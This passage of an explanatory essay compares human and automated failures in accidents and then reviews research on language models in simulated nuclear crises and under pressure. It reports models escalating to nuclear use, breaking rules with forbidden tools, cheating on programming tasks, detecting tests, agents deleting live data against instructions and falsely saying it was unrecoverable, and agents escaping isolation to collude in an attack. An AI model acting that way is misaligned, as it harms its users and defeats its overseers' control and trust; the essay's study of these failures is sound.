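| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
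| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Instead, it predicted her path mainly from her current classification. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

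The engineers had limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. Within these limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour (20 metres a second) needs about 42 metres to stop. By this rough calculation, the software would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, when it was still predicting that Herzberg would move along the next lane.

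The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held back from braking for one second without alerting the driver. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the delay to Uber's concern that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. If the collision was unavoidable after that second, the design allowed only a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. If it had braked at its own limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software registered the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour.

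Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, could have braked or steered at any time. She had looked down towards her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber later removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's history when its category changed. When the company ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than four seconds before it. This suggests the flaw was fixable, but the company ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew.

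### Automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

In each of these failures, the designers relied on a person to correct the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that person would often fail. Designers automate tasks because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must take over when something unusual goes wrong, which demands more skill than routine work, but they get less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge added that if a computer makes decisions faster or better than a person can, that person cannot check them in real time. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

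The Patriot's record fits her argument. In a briefing reported by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything in the air. Hawley recalls a general describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After the first Gulf War, the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people on its crews. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Ships' crews have had similar trouble. *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes a US Navy review of the 2017 collision of USS John S. McCain, which killed 10 sailors. The review found that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

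People who are paying attention can still trust a machine too much, as the operators at Three Mile Island trusted the light on their panel. This automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to act on a false alert despite evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor accurate gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

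Professionals make such errors too. In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, nearly all the airline pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Most later remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there. The crew of the Vincennes also had false memories that fitted their beliefs.

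Despite the risk of automation bias, a user who is right 80 per cent of the time will do better on average by following an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time. But it is hard to know when the aid is likely to be wrong, and users learn little about that from a machine that almost never fails.

### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet pilot shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more (Paul Scharre, *Army of None*). The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellite's sensors had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

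Petrov later said he had reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. Ground radar showed no missiles. The Patriot crew in Kuwait knew much less about what to expect from a real attack or about their system's weaknesses, and had little other evidence to check it against. But most of Petrov's account comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he admitted that he had been far from certain. He also had no authority to launch anything, so nobody can say that a different report would have led to war.

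### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses the replies to calculate how soon the planes will meet, and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

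The Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Ongoing maintenance had switched off his visual collision warning and disrupted the telephones, so German controllers who saw the danger could not reach him. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev crew and an instruction to descend to the DHL crew.

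The Tupolev's co-pilot said that the collision avoidance system, TCAS, had instructed them to climb. Another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The DHL crew was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS gave its instructions, killing all 71 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren.

German investigators reported in 2004 that the Tupolev crew had acted against a correct TCAS instruction, but also that the rules for conflicts between TCAS and a controller were incomplete and partly contradictory. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if the Tupolev crew had climbed as TCAS instructed, or if the DHL crew had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as the controller instructed. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the DHL crew followed TCAS, and the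 controller could not see what TCAS had told them.

The Überlingen collision, like the Three Mile Island accident, came after a warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. After Überlingen, ICAO made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Engineers also improved the software. It had been designed on the assumption that both crews would obey, and it did not reverse its instruction to the DHL crew when the Tupolev also descended.

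### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped many of its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). A computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb, then returns control to the pilot.

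In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulled it out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s the system's developers and the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

That figure may include some pilots who would have pulled up in time without help, and it comes from organisations with an interest in the system. The evidence for individual rescues is better than usual for safety equipment, because flight data show where the aircraft was heading and an unconscious pilot cannot pull up.

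Auto GCAS's designers worried about false alarms as much as Uber's engineers did, because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. They therefore made it wait until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, and then manoeuvre hard at once. Uber's software also waited until very late, but once it calculated that it could not prevent the collision, it did little to reduce the severity. F-16 pilots can override Auto GCAS at any time.

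### Driverless and human crash rates

Unlike the other cases, driverless taxis have a count of both errors and miles driven. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles that cars from the American company Waymo had driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars had roughly four-fifths fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

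The researchers work for Waymo. Their estimate of the human crash rate also depends on adjustments, because people leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and they had driven little in snow or on fast rural roads. The results may therefore not apply to other places or to other companies' software.

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death (exp(−2.75 × 1.09) ≈ 0.05), so a fleet would need at least that many death-free miles to show convincingly that it was safer than human drivers. Over the 56.7 million miles in the published Waymo comparison,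 the chance would be 54 per cent. That comparison is therefore strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths, although Waymo's cars have driven much further since then.

A 2024 study in *Nature Communications* by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding matched accidents involving automated and human-driven vehicles. In most situations the automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident, but their odds were about five times higher than those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and about twice as high in turns. These results give reason to suspect particular weaknesses in automated driving, although some of the automated vehicles still had a person driving. The study was based on accident reports, which don't include the safe journeys in each condition, so it does not establish how often either group crashes.

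### What separates the successes from the failures

TCAS and Auto GCAS base their decisions on position and movement, which instruments can measure directly. The Patriot and Uber systems had to identify objects, and they failed when an object did not fit their designers' categories. The Aegis system on the Vincennes likewise measured the airliner's height correctly but could not identify the plane as an airliner. Accurate measurement also requires more than one source. MCAS had a simple physical quantity to measure and failed because it relied on a single sensor.

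The consequences of a wrong action also differ. A needless TCAS instruction usually moves an airliner a few hundred feet. A driverless car that stops needlessly delays its passengers and may be hit from behind. Nobody can undo a Patriot strike on a friendly aircraft. Under the threshold formula, a Patriot therefore needs much stronger evidence before it fires, or a person who uses the remaining time to check. In Kuwait, waiting less than a minute might have prevented the error.

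Successful systems also tend to have had far more realistic practice. Waymo had tens of millions of miles to compare with human driving, while the Patriot had only nine real ballistic missiles to engage during a month of war. The selection problem applies to these cases too, so the conditions are an unproven guide to where automation is likely to work.

The division of work between people and machines also matters. An F-16 pilot flies the aircraft and stays in practice, while Auto GCAS monitors for rare emergencies, which it can do for years without the boredom a person would feel. Vasquez, by contrast, had to watch a machine drive and be ready to take over within a second or two.

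## How language models behave in simulated crises and under pressure

The automated systems in the last section follow fixed rules or sort objects into categories. A language model can read a plain-language description of a crisis and recommend what to do, so it could take over more of a commander's judgment. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Kenneth Payne of King's College London: "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," though he added that such models already advise human strategists. Most of the evidence on how language models would handle a crisis comes from simulations, but AI agents have also destroyed real data.

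### The first war games

War games are the nearest equivalent for language models to the decisions over Sakhalin and the Strait of Hormuz. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play the governments of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No people played the same game, so we don't know whether they would have escalated less.

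*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of national security experts with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's decision. The simulated players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds did not make them behave as the human players with those backgrounds had.

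Both teams used models of the GPT-4 generation, which is now more than three years old.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another: Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025). Their developers have since released several successors. Each model led a nuclear-armed state loosely based on one of the superpowers of about 1960. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one action while taking another. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

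Payne ran 21 games. In 95 per cent of them at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 per cent as the share of games with nuclear threats, rather than nuclear use. Eight of the 30 actions available to the models involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

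Twelve of the games had a deadline, and two of the models did very differently in them.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: median peak escalation (maximum 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: games won against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: median peak escalation | about 850 | about 850 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, came to predict restraint. On turn 19, just before the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which it described as "controlled". All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in its eight games with deadlines, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if deadlines made no difference. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

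The deadline also differed from the time pressure in human experiments, which makes people decide on less evidence. GPT-5.2 could calculate for as long on the last turn as on the first, but holding back became riskier near the deadline because a side that was still behind when it arrived would lose. The Soviet commanders were in a similar position when the airliner over Sakhalin was about to leave Soviet airspace.

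*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study's escalation totals for each model include accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, the software sometimes replaced a model's nuclear action with a more extreme one, which happened 46 times. The objection matters most for all-out nuclear war, the rarest outcome, which occurred twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it. In one of the accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning. But the accidents make up about 7 per cent of some 650 choices, so they cannot account for the models' general readiness to escalate.

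### A much larger test with fewer nuclear strikes

Nobody seems to have repeated the tournament with human players. The closest thing to a check is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 written scenarios by experts in international relations. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

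Part of the gap between these figures and Payne's arises because these count answers and his count games. The two sides in his games made an average of about 31 choices in total. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one strike, which is half the share he observed. The rest of the gap may come from the rewards for escalating, or from opponents provoking each other over many turns.

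The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Human experts might contradict themselves too, but Jensen and colleagues did not test any.

Some of the questions had added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. These sentences increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes by about 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no clear effect on the other five. The country being advised mattered more, with the share averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different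 nuclear policies, but a difference that comes from language alone is harder to defend. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### Why a game may not predict command

A model that launches a missile in a game may just be playing to win. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which a successful nuclear launch ends the match, 46 of 54 matches ended that way. Victory in Payne's games depended on territory, not on how many people died. The rules barely penalized a mistaken attack, so under the threshold formula, a low threshold for attacking was correct play.

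The models were also playing assigned roles. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk, and one scenario included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that they would all have been as aggressive with calmer instructions.

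Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' aggression to their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different books. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are evidence only about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

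A model may also detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not quite as well as people could. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could be safer or more dangerous in real command than in a simulation.

### Rules, deadlines and targets

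Other researchers give a model a task, a rule and a reason to break the rule. The largest such study, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 models on nearly 6,000 simulated tasks. Each task came with two software tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions prohibited the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so a model was free to give up but could finish the task only by breaking the rule.

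After a first round without pressure, the researchers sent up to 12 messages of increasing urgency, each starting a new round. When the pressure was a deadline, the time left shrank from over six months to under an hour. Other versions threatened the model with replacement, cut its resources or warned of financial losses. The early messages came from automated systems and the last ones from senior executives or board members.

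On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of tasks without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of pressure, because the pressured models had 13 rounds in which to break the rule rather than one. The last column of the table shows how often a model would break the rule at least once in 13 independent rounds if every round carried the same risk as the first.

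| Model | Without pressure | With pressure | Expected from 13 rounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | almost 100% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rule more often than the extra rounds could explain. Pressure may still have affected the other models, because a model that refuses a task once will often refuse it again, which makes the figures in the last column too high. More than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after one of the messages, which suggests that the messages had an effect. But a fair comparison would require running the models through 13 rounds of errors without any pressure.

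When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, they answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time, so using it resembles a violation, in Reason's terms, more than a mistake. Some of the models' apparent caution was a reaction to alarming words. When the researchers gave the same tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warning in place, average use under pressure rose to 64.2 per cent, and use by OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent.

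All 12 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, but later experiments have found similar problems without threats. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents planning trips met fewer of the user's requirements when the task was longer or the tools were unreliable, though their itineraries still looked reasonable. This suggests some of the rule-breaking in PropensityBench came from the repeated errors.

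*EAIR* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that handled customers' complaints with a shared limit of $40 in total compensation per quarter. Each agent could approve up to $20 on its own. The researchers ran 60 trials with ten models, half under mild pressure to meet performance targets and half under strong pressure with repeated warnings from a manager. The teams exceeded the limit in 48 trials, and in 47 of those they did so through several payments that were each within an agent's authority. Strong pressure raised the average total from about $63, already far over the limit, to about $72. The main weakness was that the agents did not keep to the shared total, and greater resistance to pressure would not have prevented this.

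*BazaarBench* (2026) tested agents that buy and sell second-hand goods for their users. Agents given a deadline made 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 without one, and the share that went wrong because of something the seller did rose from 14 to 19 per cent. In nearly all of these failures, the seller had also promised the item to someone else. The agents under pressure met their buying and selling targets more often, so like hurried people, they worked faster but made more errors. However, only they had been told the targets, so the deadline may not be the only cause. In a market run on GPT-5.5, one of the newer models, the share of failures did not rise.

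### How a system without a body responds to urgency

Mentioning a deadline can change what a language model does, because the model works out each word of its answer from all the text that came before. This happens even though the model has no stress hormones and the deadline does not shorten its calculations. Its training texts contain many people who cut corners when time was short, so a deadline can make it more likely to do the same. Suppose an agent would normally skip a safety check 5 per cent of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. If the words "one hour left" multiply those odds by five, they become 5 to 19, and the agent skips the check about 21 per cent of the time.

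Further training may strengthen this effect. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that has learned to finish what users say is urgent may give too little weight to a rule that forbids it. The model may also treat an order from a board member as permission to make an exception. Payne suggests that training on human preferences gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of a ban, and that the model crossed it when it faced certain defeat. He could not check this because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

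In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to emotions such as desperation and calm. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. When they strengthened the pattern for calm, it cheated less often. The experiment is evidence that something that functions like an emotion can influence a model's choices, but it does not show that the model feels anything.

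### Anchoring, first diagnoses and confident users

Psychologists can safely reproduce several of the errors of judgment made in the five disasters. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. In 2024 Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found that numerical hints also shifted the answers of GPT-4 and other models, and that telling a model to ignore the hint or reason step by step did not reliably prevent this.

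In the same year, Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro medical cases that earlier researchers had used to reveal biases in physicians. The models were generally more biased than the doctors had been. For example, their diagnoses could change when the same symptoms appeared in a different order. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

The operators at Three Mile Island kept to their first diagnosis for two hours as the evidence against it accumulated. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, but no people, for a similar weakness by giving them the details of a task one message at a time. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the models received everything at once. When the researchers put the same fragments into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions, so the wording had not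 caused the drop. The models had guessed at a solution too early and then relied on it as more details arrived.

A team led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind found a possible remedy in 2025. They asked models such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o a question, gave them advice from another source, and let them answer again. The models were more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it than when it was hidden. Hiding the answer gives a model something like the advantage Brian Mehler had when he arrived at Three Mile Island with no diagnosis to defend. A user can easily do this by starting a new conversation that contains only the instrument readings, though the model may still misread them in the same way.

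Kumaran's team also found that the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues measured this deference by disputing the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases. They switched from a wrong answer to a correct one in 44 per cent of cases, and from a correct answer to a wrong one in 15 per cent. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when the objection cited a supposed source.

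People also defer to others. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, volunteers went along with an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the group gave it. Group pressure of this kind is too different from a disagreement with a single user to serve as a baseline for models. Myra Cheng and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2025 and found that 11 models endorsed users' accounts of their own behaviour about 50 per cent more often than people did. A model that defers this easily would be a poor replacement for Willem Schreuder, the flight engineer at Tenerife, whose doubt could help only if he held to it after his captain answered "Oh, yes".

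### Agents that destroyed real data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after a query returned no data, and that the database could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and restored it, but the loss would have been permanent if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones so that an agent working on one could not damage the other.

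Another user, Anuraag Gupta, was less lucky in the same month. He asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it then moved overwrote the one before, and nearly all of them were lost. The agent treated issuing the command as proof that it had worked, much as the crew at Three Mile Island took an indicator light as proof that a valve had closed. Trying to list the folder's contents before moving any files would have revealed the error.

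In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them immediately, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The software had condensed the conversation because it had grown so long, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait. If so, the error was closer to a lapse of memory than to a violation, and more training in obedience would not have prevented it because the agent no longer had the instruction.

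All three accounts come mainly from the users and, like the five disasters, they cannot supply an error rate.

The Replit agent's claim to have panicked is weak evidence of what went wrong. The record contains an instruction, an empty result and a deletion. The agent gave its explanation afterwards, in reply to a question, and "I panicked" is what a person might well write after deleting a database. Anthropic's experiment suggests that some internal pattern resembling panic could have played a part, but only measurements taken at the time could confirm it. The same caution applies to the explanations in PropensityBench. Sehwag and colleagues found that many models cited the pressure as their reason for using the forbidden tool, and took this as confirmation that the pressure had influenced them. A change in how often the models break the rule is better evidence, because it does not depend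 on the models' explanations of their own behaviour.

A much larger incident in July 2026 left investigators more evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and not to steal the answers. Messages written during an attack are better evidence of motive than an apology written afterwards, though they may also leave out the agents' real motives. If METR is right, the agents did not need fear or a deadline to do serious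 harm.

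## Which failings are human and which a machine would share

In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that, according to leaked findings, the inquiry into Iran Air 655 blamed the sailors who misread the radar data, not the Aegis system that supplied it. That doesn't establish that a machine in their place would have spared the airliner. We can test this by imagining a machine in the person's place, with the same information, instructions, incentives and time, and asking whether the outcome changes. The failing was the person's if the outcome changes, and one the machine would have shared if it doesn't.

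Keeping everything else the same matters because people tend to compare a real crew with an ideal machine. A computer with better sensors and clearer orders might have saved the airliner, but so might a crew with those advantages. Nobody can run the test on a past accident, so the verdicts below are based on how machines have behaved in similar situations. "Human only" means a machine of that kind would not have the failing.

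| Failing | Where it appears | Conventional automation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Korean Air Lines 007 (suspected) | Human only | Human only |
| Fear for one's life or career | Tenerife, Korean Air Lines 007, Iran Air 655 | Human only | Uncertain |
| Deference to rank | Tenerife | Human only | Shared |
| Narrowed attention | Tenerife, Iran Air 655 | Human only | Uncertain |
| Distorting evidence to fit expectation | Three Mile Island, Korean Air Lines 007, Iran Air 655 | Uncertain | Shared |
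| A wrong model of the system | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Shared | Shared |
| False or missing instrument data | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Shared | Shared |
| Ambiguous messages | Tenerife, Iran Air 655 | Uncertain | Shared |
| Fixation on finishing the task | Tenerife, Korean Air Lines 007, Chernobyl | Shared | Shared |
| Orders that favour acting | Korean Air Lines 007, Iran Air 655 | Shared | Shared |

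### The reasons for the verdicts

Software does not get tired. A language model can lose an early instruction during a long task, as Summer Yue's email agent apparently did, but this happens because its memory is limited, and rest would not help. It is unclear how much replacing tired people would have helped in these accidents, because investigators only suspected fatigue.

The people who set a machine's threshold for acting have lives and careers to lose, even though the machine does not. A Soviet officer who expected a reprimand for letting an intruder escape would have had the same reason to make a machine quick to fire. Language models may also respond to threats directly. Some broke more rules when experimenters threatened to replace them, although it is unclear how much the threats contributed.

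An automatic warning at Tenerife would have kept sounding regardless of the captain's rank, but a language model might have backed down, since models often abandon correct answers when a user disputes them.

Aegis tracked both the gunboats and the airliner, while Captain Rogers spent most of his time on the gunboats. Conventional software can monitor everything its designers connect to it, however alarming the situation. Language models are less dependable. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models often missed information in the middle of a long text, though they made good use of information near the beginning or end. Newer models handle long texts better, but it is uncertain how well they would cope with the hundred alarms at Three Mile Island.

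Conventional software does not distort a number that it reads from an instrument, but software that sorts objects into categories can make a similar error. Uber's test car predicted Elaine Herzberg's path from its latest classification of her, without using the movement it had already measured. Language models tend to keep relying on an early answer as more details arrive, much as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

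People easily pass a mistaken understanding of a system on to machines. Designers of some Westinghouse plants based the automatic injection on the same belief about the pressurizer level that misled the crew at Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, the automatic shutdown used the same faulty rods as the manual one. A language model trained today would probably identify a stuck relief valve as a likely cause at once, because its training data include reports on Three Mile Island. But that knowledge came from the accident, and operators trained since 1979 have it too. A model trained only on the manuals of 1979 would have learned the same mistaken rule as the crew.

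At Tenerife, a language model could have detected the two meanings of "We are now at take-off" and prompted the crew to clarify, but the controller could have done the same. Conventional automation could not have interpreted the sentence. A system that accepted only coded clearances would have avoided the problem, but it would have replaced the decision-maker and also changed the information received.

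Machines can also persist with a task for too long. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots had repeatedly raised it. Language models have used forbidden tools when the permitted ones failed, although they could have given up. A machine may persist because it has no instruction for when to stop, whereas a person under pressure may forget that stopping is an option.

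### Replacing the operator or the captain on the Vincennes

A program could easily have replaced the tactical information coordinator, who said the airliner was descending. Aegis had the correct altitude, so a program that announced it would have reported a climb. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but Admiral Crowe, in his comments in the US Department of Defense's report, doubted that they had all reached that view independently. A correct announcement might therefore have prevented several errors at once.

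A program can announce the altitude without controlling the missiles. Crowe suggested an even simpler step, examining ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Whether this would have saved the airliner depends on how much the false report influenced Rogers, and his superiors disagreed about that. The F-14 label would still have been on the screen, because a different operator's error had put it there.

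If a machine had instead replaced Rogers and received only his crew's reports, its estimate of the danger would have been as wrong as his, because those reports described an F-14 descending towards the ship and ignoring warnings. Rogers let the aircraft come closer than the 20 nautical miles at which Lustig had said the ship would fire. A machine that strictly applied that limit would have fired about a minute and a half earlier, before anyone reported a descent.

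The result might have been different if the machine had read the Aegis data directly. This would arguably be a fair test, because Rogers could have called up the altitude on his own console. The machine would then have had data showing a climbing aircraft with a civil code, and its decision would have depended on whose reasoning its designers had copied. A program based on Crowe's view of the threat might well have fired, while one based on the reasoning of David Carlson, captain of USS Sides, would probably have waited.

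The case for replacing the operator with a machine is much stronger than the case for replacing Rogers. The operator had to report a number that the ship had already measured correctly, and anyone could have checked a machine that did the same. Rogers had to judge what the people in an unidentified aircraft intended, which no instrument could measure.

### A machine with the Soviet orders

A fixed-rule system given the 17:53 order to destroy the aircraft if it violated the border could have fired about nine minutes before Osipovich did. The officers wasted several chances to reconsider in those minutes, including his report that the aircraft's lights were on, but a machine that fired at the border would have given them none.

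A faster machine might have fired even earlier, over the high seas. At 18:09 an officer ordered the target destroyed, then told the controller to wait until it had crossed the border. A system that acted on the first order within a second would have fired before the second order came.

A machine might have done better than the officers if its orders had allowed it to fire only at an aircraft that a pilot had identified as military. Osipovich reported that he could not identify the type in the dark, so the machine would have held its fire. General Kornukov might have persuaded himself to ignore such a rule. But if the rule had allowed identification by radar code, the machine would have fired, because the operators on Sakhalin had already given the aircraft a code that meant one military aircraft.

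A language model's decision is harder to predict. It could have read the officers' remarks about the steady course and the lights, and might have taken them more seriously than Kornukov did. But the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace, and in Payne's war games one model became far more aggressive as a deadline approached. Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same question, so the decision whether to shoot down the airliner might have varied from one run to the next.

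### Arkin's argument and the replies

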